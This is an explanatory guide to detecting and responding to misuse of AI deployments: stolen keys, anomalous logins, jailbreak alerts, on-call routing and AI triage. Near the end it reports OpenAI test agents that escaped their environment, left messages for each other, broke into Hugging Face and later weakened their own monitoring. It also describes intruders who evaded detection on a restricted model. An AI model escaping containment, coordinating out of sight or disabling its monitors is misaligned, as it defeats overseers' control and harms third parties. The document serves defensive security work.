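If an employee's account logs in from London and, two hours later, from Singapore, the employee would have had to travel about 10,850 km at about 5,400 km/h, six times the speed of an airliner. Software should ignore short distances, where this calculation is unreliable. For example, two logins 30 seconds apart from places 50 km apart imply a speed of 6,000 km/h, but the cause may be a phone switching from wifi to a mobile network whose equipment is in another town.

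A new authentication method can be a better clue than a new location. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group that got into email accounts mainly through device code phishing. Device codes let people log in on equipment without a keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code on another device. The attacker starts a login and tricks the victim into entering the code on the genuine login page. The login succeeds at the first attempt, and the victim may be using a familiar computer, but a device code login would be unusual for an office worker who had never used one before.

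The group then registered its own devices with the victims' organisations. A monitor that treats every registered device as familiar would stop flagging them, so the registration itself is worth flagging.

The software records each administrator's actions and flags powerful ones that are new or rare for that person. At the retailer, these might include creating an API key, raising a spending limit or turning off a log. The check has to run continuously. In one break-in that Anthropic investigated, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

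### Sudden changes in volume or cost

Suppose one of the retailer's programs writes product descriptions, and its key uses an average of 40,000 tokens an hour. The standard deviation, which measures how much the hourly figure normally varies, is 8,000. One hour, the key uses 400,000 tokens. The usual measure of how far that is from normal is:

z = (usage − average) / standard deviation = (400,000 − 40,000) / 8,000 = 45

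Real hourly usage is less regular than a bell curve. Under a bell curve, a value more than 3 deviations above the average would occur about once in 740 hours, and one 45 deviations above practically never. But a manager who orders new descriptions for the whole Christmas range could also produce a score of 45. The score is very good evidence that something has changed, but much weaker evidence that somebody has stolen the key.

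A lower threshold catches more misuse but causes more false alarms. If the retailer has 50 keys and checks each one every hour, a threshold of 3 deviations would cause one or two false alarms a day by chance. A threshold of 5 would remove nearly all of those, but a thief who took only 12,000 extra tokens an hour, or 1.5 deviations, would probably go unnoticed for weeks.

A running total can catch slow theft of this kind. Statisticians call the method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

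new total = old total + z − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

In normal hours z averages zero, so the total keeps falling back to zero. When the thief is active, z averages 1.5 and the total grows by about 1 an hour. It passes a limit of 10 after about ten hours, by which time the thief has taken roughly 120,000 tokens.

The retailer should run the same calculations on cost, because a thief who switches the key to a model that costs ten times as much can spend ten times the money without using any more tokens.

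### Innocent causes and better baselines

The software compares new activity with a baseline, which is a record of normal use. The retailer can avoid many false alarms by choosing a better baseline.

A VPN sends a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so an employee in London may appear to be in Singapore a minute after turning one on. The device and session usually stay the same, and colleagues may share the new address. The retailer can list its own VPN's addresses and leave them out of the speed calculation, but it should not otherwise treat them as safe. The espionage group stole credentials for a VPN at a North African government technology authority and used them to take over the authority's central account server.

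Suppose another of the retailer's keys uses 20,000 tokens an hour for most of the day and 260,000 an hour between 2 and 4 a.m., when a batch job translates product reviews. A batch job is a large piece of work that a program does in one go, often at night. The key's average is also 40,000, but its standard deviation is about 66,000. The table compares one baseline for the whole day with a separate baseline for each hour, assuming hourly standard deviations of 5,000 at noon and 20,000 at night.

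| Event | Tokens in the hour | z, one baseline for the day | z, baseline for that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal batch job at 2 a.m. | 260,000 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Thief uses the key at noon | 200,000 | 2.4 | 36 |

With a threshold of 3, the single baseline raises a false alarm every night and misses the thief. Hourly baselines correct both mistakes, though a thief who knew the schedule could hide 20,000 extra tokens in the nightly job. Hourly baselines also need more history, because four weeks of records provide only four examples of each of the week's 168 hours, too few for a reliable standard deviation. The retailer could get more examples by combining similar hours, such as all weekday nights.

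A product launch or a sale raises usage in many places at once, so it helps to compare an account with its peers:

adjusted rise = (account's usage / its normal usage) / (peers' usage / their normal usage)

If one key's usage rises tenfold on the morning of a sale and similar keys' usage rises ninefold, the adjusted rise is only about 1.1-fold. If the similar keys' usage is unchanged, the adjusted rise is tenfold, and someone should investigate.

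Peer groups also help with new accounts, which have no history. The retailer could compare a new support worker with the rest of the support team. Microsoft's alert for unusual sensitive data, by contrast, does not trigger for a period after a customer adds a new AI resource.

Whichever baseline the retailer uses, it should leave out activity that staff are still investigating. Otherwise, a theft that lasts long enough becomes part of the normal pattern.

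### Access and usage alerts in Microsoft Defender for Cloud

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, whose jailbreak alerts appeared earlier, uses many of these signals. The table lists its access and usage alerts for AI applications as of February 2026, along with possible innocent causes at the retailer.

| Alert | Trigger | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious user agent | The user agent contains abnormal values that Microsoft's researchers associate with malicious activity | A security tester's tool |
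| Access from a Tor address | The request came through Tor, a network that hides people's real addresses | An employee who uses Tor for privacy |
| Access from a suspicious address | The address has taken part in attacks on other targets | A shared VPN server that a criminal also uses |
| Access anomaly | The user agent, address range or authentication method differs from the earlier pattern | A new version of the app |
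| Wallet attack: recurring requests | One AI resource receives many identical requests | A program that keeps retrying after an error |
| Wallet attack: volume anomaly | The volume of requests and responses does not fit the resource's history | A sale |
| Suspicious high-risk operation | A service principal, Microsoft's term for a program's identity, performs an administrative operation that could open up restricted AI resources | A new script for installing updates |

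The alerts for known bad addresses and user agents need no history, so they can work on the first day. They will miss a thief who uses an ordinary home connection and copies the user agent of the retailer's own app. The access anomaly alert might catch that thief, because the address range would still be new.

The alert for recurring requests could cause false alarms for the retailer. If its app has a button that sends "Where is my order?", thousands of customers will send identical requests every day. Microsoft's catalogue gives no thresholds for any of these alerts, so the retailer would have to run them for a few weeks to learn how many false alarms they cause.

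Defender's alert for credentials in a model's response can reveal a theft before the thief uses anything.

### How thieves get AI keys and what they do with them

Developers sometimes write a key into an app's code so that the app can call another service. Anyone who downloads the app can then unpack it and read the key. Anthropic investigated a French-speaking criminal who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps, unpack them and search them for secrets. Software tested these secrets and posted those that worked to a group on the messaging service Telegram, sorted by more than 100 types of source. A second system collected access tokens for GitHub, where programmers store code. The two systems provided the initial access for most of the confirmed break-ins that Anthropic associates with this person.

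The criminal was one of several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In several break-ins, the affiliates obtained a victim's AI keys from the victim's business software suppliers. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain.

The owner of a key stolen in this way might see no failed logins and no malware, because the theft happened on a supplier's computers. The attacks would appear to the provider to come from the owner's account. The key's usage would be the best evidence, but an owner who looks only at the monthly bill might not check it until the three weeks were over.

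Thieves can also sell a stolen key, or keep it and run a relay, a server that uses the key to forward requests from paying customers. Buyers pay less than the provider's price, and the owner gets the bill. If the owner cancels the key, the seller puts another one into the relay. The log of a key used in a relay would show activity at all hours, in many languages and on unrelated subjects, perhaps with models that the owner has never used.

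The available figures, such as the 24 working AI keys in Okta's batch of stolen data, describe individual thefts and do not show how many AI keys criminals hold overall. One ShinyHunters affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. That speed suggests that a business may have very little time to cancel its credentials after a break-in at a supplier.

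The retailer can make theft easier to detect by giving each program its own key and allowing each key to work only from that program's servers. A thief who tries a copied key elsewhere then gets an error, which the retailer can treat as a warning. The retailer can also leave a decoy key in its code that no program uses. Any attempt to use the decoy is almost certainly malicious, so the retailer doesn't need a baseline of normal use to detect it, but the decoy catches only thieves who try that key.

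### The unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Detection is harder when intruders have help from the person whose credentials they are using. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and offered it only to about 50 organisations for defensive security work. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg cited an unnamed person and documents, and saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

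According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, had exposed details about Anthropic's other models, and the group used them to guess the new model's web address. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) mentions a further report that unauthorised users had exploited shared accounts and API keys at vendors that do security testing.

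Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. It did not name the vendor. Techopedia cites people familiar with the matter who linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the API that ordinary customers use. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the failure to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those at the vendor.

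The public learned of the access from a reporter, not from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said Anthropic should have been able to stop unauthorised use because it can "log and track model use". Hart concludes that the company was not watching closely enough, especially since the Mercor breach was already known when Mythos came out.

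Little has emerged since. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, reports that the group had access for two weeks before being cut off. That fits the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report, but it is second-hand. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) repeats one unnamed person's claim that the US government suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5, a later model. That suspicion is unconfirmed and does not concern the forum group.

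### What monitoring could have shown

A detector that scanned the group's prompts for signs of hacking would probably have found nothing. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gave the model harmless tasks, and SiliconANGLE adds that it reportedly avoided offensive security tasks to evade detection. These harmless tasks might have looked unusual compared with other users' activity, since most organisations had received the model for security work. But many people try a new model on something trivial first, and a contractor that evaluates models has good reason to test it on many kinds of tasks.

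A baseline for Mythos would not have helped much either. The group started on launch day, so there was no earlier period of normal use, and any baseline built over the next two weeks would have included the group's activity.

The login records are more promising. If several people used one contractor's credentials, the account may have had more devices than one person would own, or sessions open in distant places at the same time. But if the vendor's staff already shared accounts, as Hackread's report suggests some did, many devices on one account would have been normal. Anthropic also might not have had those details, because the people using a vendor's platform, like the retailer's customers, may all reach the model from the same address with the same key.

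Anthropic could also have checked each account that used Mythos against a list of those allowed to. If the contractor's account had no permission for Mythos, this check would have flagged its first request, and the system could have refused it. The check would have found nothing wrong if the account did have permission, and the published reports don't establish whether it did. The list may also have been long. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, a security chief at another company, who thinks thousands of people probably had access across the approved organisations.

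Guessing an address can leave traces too, because each wrong guess produces an error. A provider could set up decoy addresses that follow its usual naming pattern but lead to no real model, and flag anyone who tries them. Ram Varadarajan, whose company sells similar decoys, recommended them after the Mythos case. Decoys would have caught this group only if it had tried one before the real address.

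Anthropic's monitoring did better against an intrusion later in the year, by the company's own account. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) describes how outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that the company closed off the access the same day. The two cases are hard to compare because the researchers entered Anthropic's internal systems, while the forum group went through a vendor.

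### AI agents as users

The retailer's assistant is also a user, because it reads the order database through its own service account. A baseline designed for people doesn't suit it, because it works at all hours and doesn't travel or change devices. Thousands of requests at 3 a.m. are normal for it. If it runs in data centres in London and Singapore at once, the speed calculation will flag it repeatedly. But a single request from anywhere else strongly suggests that somebody has copied its credentials, whereas a person might just be on holiday.

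The retailer can write down much of the assistant's normal behaviour before deploying it, including its network addresses, the model it calls, the tools it needs and the data it may read. Rules based on this list need no usage history. For behaviour that varies with the number of customers, a ratio works better than a total. Suppose the assistant handles 42,000 exchanges in a typical hour and looks up 50,000 orders, or about 1.2 per exchange. During a sale both figures may triple, but the ratio stays the same. If the assistant looks up 84,000 orders during 42,000 exchanges, the ratio is 2.0, and someone may be using its account to collect customers' addresses.

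These baselines can suddenly go out of date when developers release a new version. If the returns service starts making the assistant look up two orders instead of one, every hour after the release will seem abnormal. The software should therefore track releases and start a new baseline for the affected behaviour once staff have confirmed that the change is the one the developers intended.

An agent that uses an employee's login can make the account look stolen. If an employee leaves a programming agent running overnight under their own account, the log would show the employee working at 3 a.m. from a cloud company's address, faster than anyone can type. If the agent has its own identity, and the log records which employee it is working for, the retailer can keep separate baselines for the agent and the employee.

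Access monitoring cannot detect a prompt injection, because an agent following hidden instructions still uses its own credentials from its usual address. The retailer also has to monitor what the agent does with its tools and data.

Microsoft has a separate set of alerts for AI agents built on its own agent service. In February 2026, the set included four alerts for access and usage, all in preview, which covered suspicious IP addresses, access through Tor, suspicious user agents and abnormal volume. It had no equivalent of the access anomaly alert. A thief who copied an agent's key would trigger none of the four by using it moderately, from an ordinary IP address and with an ordinary user agent. The retailer could catch that thief with its own rule to flag any use of the key from outside its data centres.

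## From alert to the person on call

The retailer's detectors flag messages, logins, keys and tool use, and nobody could answer all those flags by phone. Software and staff reduce them to a few urgent calls in eight steps:

1. Merge duplicate flags. Forty flags on one customer in an evening become one alert with a count of forty.
2. Add context, such as the customer's history, the records the assistant opened and any software released that day.
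3. Join guardrail and access signals that concern the same identity.
4. Set a severity.
5. Choose the team that can do something about the problem.
6. Notify that team, by phone if the matter is urgent.
7. Wait a fixed time for someone to acknowledge the alert, which means confirming that they have seen it and are dealing with it.
8. If nobody does, call the next person.

*Being On-Call*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, advises teams to aim for about one alert per incident so that responders can work on the problem instead of sorting duplicate alerts.

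### Joining signals about one identity

A prompt detector records a customer number, while a login monitor may record only a device or network address. To join their signals, the software needs a table that links these identifiers, and many organisations may not have a good one. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 security staff for SANS, a training organisation. It quotes Maxim Deweerdt, an incident responder, who finds that most teams have carefully planned how they monitor computers but have only assumed they can monitor identities.

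Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested one way of combining signals in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Each signal gets a weight:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here s is the detector's score, from 0 to 1, and f is how many times a day that rule fires. A rule that fires constantly therefore counts for little. The software then updates the identity's risk:

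new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk)(1 − w)

The risk halves every six hours. The software raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, but only if two signals support each other or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

Suppose the retailer gets 90 alerts a day for blocked bypass attempts, five a day for attempts that the filter detected but let through, and one every ten days for the assistant opening another customer's order. If these three types of alert have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, their weights are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.89. A customer with both kinds of bypass attempt has a risk of 0.43, which is too low for an alert. If the assistant also opens other customers' orders for that customer, the risk rises to 0.94.

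The formula treats every signal as separate evidence, so the software has to merge duplicates first. If it counted 300 blocked attempts separately, even a weight of 0.016 each would bring the risk to 0.99, higher than the risk for the customer who obtained strangers' orders.

In one version, a signal also passes 40% of its weight to linked identities, such as the owner of a device, but not through any identity with more than 150 links. The retailer would need that limit because all its customers use the assistant's one service account. Without the limit, one customer's suspicious activity would make all the others look suspicious too.

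With at most ten false alarms a day, this version found 81% of the attacks that left traces in several systems. When the software did not pass risk between identities, it found 62%. These are best-case results because the simulated company logged everything. On a real set of login records, Canale's pipelines found the attackers within that limit only once.

### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft gives each alert in its catalogue a severity. These are some of the ratings for AI applications:

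| Alert | Severity |
|---|---|
| Bypass attempt, blocked | Medium |
| Bypass attempt, detected but not blocked | Medium |
| Access anomaly | Medium |
| Credentials in a model's response | Medium |
| Access through Tor | High |
| Instructions hidden in invisible characters | High |
| Application uses a tool in an unexpected way | Low |
| User probes for the system's instructions or guardrails | Low |

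An attempt that reached the model has the same rating as one the filter stopped. An unexpected tool call is rated only Low, although it may be the first evidence that an attack has worked.

Microsoft can hardly do much better, because it doesn't know what each customer's application can reach. An odd tool call matters much more if the tool looks up home addresses than if it looks up the weather. Whether a call through Tor deserves its High rating also depends on the customer. The retailer's own servers make every call to the model, so a call through Tor would mean that somebody else has the key. At a university where students call the model directly, it may only come from a student who wants privacy.

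Even Microsoft's own staff have published different ratings. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a post on the company's blog, rates hidden instructions as Medium, though Microsoft may have changed the rating since. The post also recommends the same measures for blocked and unblocked bypass attempts, so it won't help a responder decide which to deal with first.

### Routing rules for the retailer

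A deployer therefore needs its own rules, based on whether the attempt succeeded and what the system could reach. The retailer might use these:

| What the assistant can reach | Attempt blocked | Not blocked, no sign that it worked | Signs that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product information | Count it | Queue | Queue |
| Customers' personal data | Queue | Analyst looks within 30 minutes | Page |
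| Refunds or changes to orders | Queue | Page | Page |

A page is an alert that interrupts someone at any hour, usually through a phone call or an app. Signs that an attempt worked include a secret in the response, another customer's order among the records opened, or a tool call that doesn't fit the customer's question. So an unexpected tool call right after an unblocked attempt would page someone, despite Microsoft's Low rating.

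Access alerts need similar rules. When a customer logs in from a new device, the system records the login but alerts no one, because thousands of customers do this every day. Any use of the assistant's service account from outside the retailer's data centres pages the person on call, because that account can read every order.

Google's *On-Call* describes how Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, sorts its alerts. The company pages someone for problems that need immediate action, emails the team about those that can wait until the next working day, and puts the rest on a dashboard. Google's own test for paging someone is whether a person must immediately do something the system can't do itself. A blocked attempt doesn't normally warrant a page, because the filter has already acted.

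Google also recommends testing a new rule for about a week before it can page anyone. During the test, the software emails the rule's author each time the rule fires. The team can then predict how many pages the rule would cause and decide whether it can handle them.

### One night at the retailer

The retailer pays an outside company to watch its alerts at night. This is common, according to Crowley, and the outside analysts often do the first check and pass serious cases to the customer's own staff. Two of the retailer's engineers are also on call for the assistant.

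| Time | What happens | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| 22:40–23:25 | One customer account sends 300 bypass attempts. The filter blocks them all | Nobody tonight. The software puts a single ticket in the SOC's morning queue |
| 01:52 | The account logs in from a new device | Nobody. The software adds the login to the ticket |
| 01:54 | The account sends another attempt. The filter detects it but has low confidence and lets it through | The night analyst, who has 30 minutes to look |
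| 02:00 | The assistant starts opening other customers' orders, about 20 a minute | Nobody yet |
| 02:01 | The software matches these orders to the ticket and raises its severity | The primary responder, by page, and the night analyst |
| 02:06 | The primary responder has not acknowledged the page | The secondary responder, by page |
| 02:08 | The secondary responder acknowledges it and opens the written procedure | The night analyst sees who has taken the case |
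| 02:14 | The secondary responder switches off the assistant's returns tool | The SOC, which takes over the investigation |

The database rule should have stopped the assistant from opening other people's orders, but the developers had forgotten to apply it to the new returns tool. By 02:14 the assistant had opened about 280 orders. If the alert had waited in a queue until 09:00, the assistant would have opened about 8,400.

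Under Microsoft's ratings, however, all of the night's events could have been rated Medium or lower, so a retailer that paged only for High alerts might not have paged anyone during the leak. Paging for Medium alerts too would have paged the responder at 22:40 and for most of the other 90 blocked-attempt alerts that day.

A responder woken at 22:40 might have prevented the leak by locking the account, but software can do that without waking anyone. The retailer could set it to lock any account that reaches 20 blocked attempts and keep it locked until morning. A few innocent customers would lose the assistant for a night, which is a minor inconvenience if they can still reach a person.

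### Time to acknowledge

In Google's examples, a network failure that costs revenue needs a response within five minutes, and a stalled batch order-processing system needs one within 30. A responder with a five-minute limit has to stay within reach of a laptop, while one with 30 minutes can run a quick errand. For security alerts, the retailer can set the limit by estimating the damage per minute. At 20 orders a minute, a five-minute wait exposes 100 orders and a 30-minute wait exposes 600.

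A second responder greatly reduces the chance that a page goes unanswered. If each responds within five minutes nine times out of ten, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one page in a hundred. But if both phones use the same network, one fault can stop the page from reaching either of them. Google can send pages by email, text message, automated phone call and app, to more than one device.

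The retailer should record the slowest acknowledgement times as well as the median, because the median can be an excellent two minutes even if one page in ten goes unanswered for an hour.

### The rota

Google's engineers spend at most 25% of their time on call, so a team that always has a primary and a secondary responder on duty needs at least eight people, each on call one week in four. Google prefers to split large teams between distant time zones so that nobody works at night, with at least six people at each site.

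Many security teams are too small for this. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock but that the most common size for a fully staffed one is two to ten people. A small team can hire outsiders to cover nights, as the retailer does, or two related teams can act as secondary responders for each other.

At the end of a shift, the responder writes a handover for the next one. If the retailer's shifts change at midnight, the handover should mention the 300 blocked attempts, even though they didn't trigger a page. Google's teams usually write a playbook entry for every alert, explaining what it means, how serious it is, how to investigate it and what the responder can do.

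The playbook should also state what the responder may do without permission. The secondary responder switched off the returns tool in only six minutes because the procedure allowed it. If that decision had required a manager's approval, the assistant would have opened another 20 orders for every minute of waiting. Switching off the whole assistant costs sales, so the retailer should decide in advance who may authorize it.

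Tired people take shortcuts. In an example from Google, an alert fires for the fourth time in a week after an outside system caused the first three. The responder will be tempted to assume the same cause again. An attacker's login could easily go unnoticed this way if the company's VPN had set off the same alert all week.

Responders also get worse with too little practice. Google wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, and its teams act out past incidents as training. New team members first shadow an experienced colleague for some shifts. The retailer could rehearse the night of the leak with its staff to check whether the secondary responder knows how to switch off a tool.

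### Which team to call

| Team | What it does well | What it may lack | When to call it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Traces logins, keys and devices across the company | Knowledge of what the assistant's tools should do | A stolen key or a suspicious login |
| The assistant's engineers | Know the tools and recent releases, and can switch off or repair a feature | Practice at investigating intruders. A hasty repair can destroy evidence | The assistant opens or changes the wrong records |
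| Trust and safety team, which enforces the rules for users | Judges what a user wrote and meant, and suspends accounts | Access to servers and logs, and often night cover | Threats, harassment or repeated attempts to get harmful content |

Responding to the leak that night required both the engineers and the SOC. The engineers could stop it fastest, but they couldn't easily tell whether the new device belonged to the customer or to someone who had stolen the account. In the morning, trust and safety would need that answer before deciding whether to ban the customer.

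Crowley's survey found that some organisations have a response team inside the SOC, some have a separate response team, and some bring in staff from other departments when an incident starts. It recommends choosing according to resources and the number of incidents. A company with one serious AI incident a year can hardly justify a dedicated team, but it still needs a list of people to call and their phone numbers.

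Customer service needs that list too. In the same survey, 77% of respondents said user reports trigger a response from their SOC, almost as many as the 78% who named automated alerts from their central log system. If a customer complains that the assistant showed them a stranger's address, whoever takes the complaint should be able to page someone.

### OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026

An alert can reach the right people in time and still fail to stop an attack. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring had detected related activity two weeks earlier.

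On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to AI agents in a test, which were using an internal software server to leave messages for each other. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

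The people who handled these alerts lacked information that colleagues had. In late May, another team had seen an agent leaving messages and several cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or its significance. Yet the staff who responded on 27 June had already found it, so the knowledge seems to have been lost within eight days as well as between teams. OpenAI has not explained how this happened.

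Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The decision of 27 June was harder at the time, because agents in a hacking test naturally do suspicious things. A written list of what the test allowed would have given the responders something to compare the activity with. Software could also have attached earlier reports about the same server to each new alert, as the retailer's software did when it added the leak to the ticket from 23:25.

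### On-call load and alert fatigue

Google allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift because each takes about six hours, including the investigation, the repair and the written review. A typical shift should have none. *On-Call* describes an invented team that has regularly had five incidents a shift for a year. Its members have time only to limit the immediate damage, so the underlying faults remain and cause more pages, and some engineers leave. When the developers' changes cause the overload, Google's on-call engineers can sometimes "give back the pager", and the developers then answer the pages until they have fixed their system. The retailer's SOC could threaten to do the same if every new version of the assistant set off many false alarms.

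Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after too many false or trivial ones. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false alarms were still the leading burden on security teams, which is expected when attacks are rare.

Surveys disagree about how many alerts go unread:

- SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) cites an earlier SANS survey in which nearly half of all alerts received no investigation and two-thirds of teams couldn't keep up.
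- Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a figure of 28% from a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security.
- Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports 63% from a survey of 1,450 people by Vectra AI.

Prophet and Vectra sell products for this problem, and a vendor sponsored the SANS paper. The surveys also asked different people, who may have differed on whether an automatically closed alert counts as investigated. They support the claim that many alerts go unread, but not a specific percentage. In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident, but this doesn't show what share of ignored alerts turned out to matter.

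The workload also varies widely. SANS calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each, since that adds up to 750 hours of work and an analyst works eight hours a day. But *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) gives the median in Prophet's survey as roughly 100 alerts a day, which would need about two analysts by the same calculation.

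### AI systems that triage alerts

Triage is the first check of an alert, which ends with someone closing it or passing it on for investigation. AI models increasingly help with this. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work. Among the teams in Prophet's survey that already ran AI, 72% said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, but 46% of those that had built their own tools had scrapped or replaced them. Faster investigations are useful only if the model doesn't close alerts about real attacks, and these surveys didn't measure how often that happens.

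Models do very well on easy tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, and classified 96 correctly. GPT-5 did slightly better. Claude's four mistakes were all false alarms that it took for attacks. However, each alert came with a file of the relevant network traffic, so the models didn't have to work out what evidence to look for.

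In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of logs from a simulated company under attack and had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, investigate 1,247 alerts using search tools. Of these alerts, 225 came from the attack. Across five common ways of organising its work, the model wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. It missed the fewest with the simplest method, in which it ran a few searches and made one decision.

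Many of the errors happened when the model's searches found nothing. With one method, the model closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong computer. Asking the model to review its own decisions increased the number of mistakes. One form of review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79, and another corrected 25 and introduced 132.

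The researchers then designed a system with separate roles. One AI agent plans the searches and proposes a decision, a second runs the searches, a third challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth, the judge, decides whether to close the alert or pass it to analysts. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, and can order more searches. This system missed seven attack alerts (3.1%). It passed about 230 alerts to analysts (18.4% of all alerts), of which roughly 218 were real attacks.

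Those numbers probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers designed it in response to failures on the same alerts they used to test it. About 18% of the alerts came from real attacks, a far higher share than most SOCs could expect, and 220 of those 225 alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. The simpler methods may also miss fewer attacks than their high miss rates suggest, because one scan can cause dozens of alerts, and an analyst who receives any of them may discover the whole attack.

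Canale measured that difference by counting the attacks whose alerts all disappeared from the analysts' queue. In the simulated company, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks.

The results improved when a fixed policy limited what the model could do. Any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more went directly to an analyst, and the model could close others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. In three simulated periods, the complete system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks it had to judge. In three new periods, the system found 57%, and the model missed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it.

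The retailer could apply the same principle with its routing table. A model could summarise alerts, sort the queue and close obvious duplicates, while anything in a "Page" box would go to a person regardless of the model's output. Staff should also reread a random sample of the alerts the model closes. If 2% of a sample of 200 turn out to be real, and the model closes 100 alerts a day, it is wrongly closing about two real alerts a day.

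### Alerts for the failure of monitoring itself

An empty alert list can mean that nobody is attacking or that the alerts are not working. In *Defender for Cloud not generating alerts for Azure OpenAI jailbreak attempts*, a post on Microsoft's help forum, Bansal (2026) described turning on the company's AI alerts and sending known jailbreak prompts for several days. The filter blocked the prompts, but no alert appeared.

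A Microsoft moderator replied that blocked activity may not always create an alert, although the company's catalogue includes an alert for blocked activity. An AI-generated reply reported finding no documented way to test the AI alerts end to end. Swift's test program, published the year before, might have helped narrow down the fault. The forum thread ends without a solution, so the cause may have been a mistake in Bansal's settings. Whatever the cause, a customer who had not tested the alerts would have assumed that nothing was wrong because none arrived.

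The retailer's simplest check is a heartbeat, a short signal that the detector sends every minute. A separate program pages someone if it misses five in a row. A heartbeat shows only that the detector is running, not that its alerts reach anyone, so a test account can also send a known bypass attempt every hour. The separate program can then page someone if the matching alert doesn't appear within ten minutes. The software should keep these tests out of the ordinary queue and the customer statistics.

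The third check looks for periods with unusually few alerts. If 90 alerts a day arrived independently and at a constant average rate, a given hour would have none about 2% of the time, and a given three-hour period would have none about once in 77,000 times. Real attempts come in bursts and follow the shop's busy hours, so the retailer should compare each period with the same hours in earlier weeks.

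These checks are of little use if whatever disables the monitor can disable them too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The retailer should run its checks from a separate account that neither the assistant nor its developers can change, and page on-call staff by a route that doesn't depend on the main alert system.

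## Stopping an incident and reporting it

An alert becomes an incident when a responder judges that there is harm or a threat of harm, and opens a case. On the night of the retailer's leak, the 300 blocked bypass attempts were not an incident, because the filter stopped them all. The attempt that got through at 01:54 was a reason to investigate. The incident began at 02:00, when the assistant first opened a stranger's order, although nobody yet knew who was typing or why the database rule had failed.

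Responders usually have to make this judgement before they know the cause, so written criteria help. The retailer might declare an incident if data has reached someone who should not have it, if the assistant has changed something without permission, or if a stranger is using a credential. It might also do so if the responder cannot rule these out within 15 minutes. If the alarm is false, a few people lose some sleep. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make this judgement on 27 June, and let the hacking test continue.

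### Containment, from one session to the whole system

Containment means stopping harm from continuing or spreading, before anyone has fixed the cause. The table lists six steps the retailer could take, roughly from narrowest to broadest.

| Step | What it stops | What may continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
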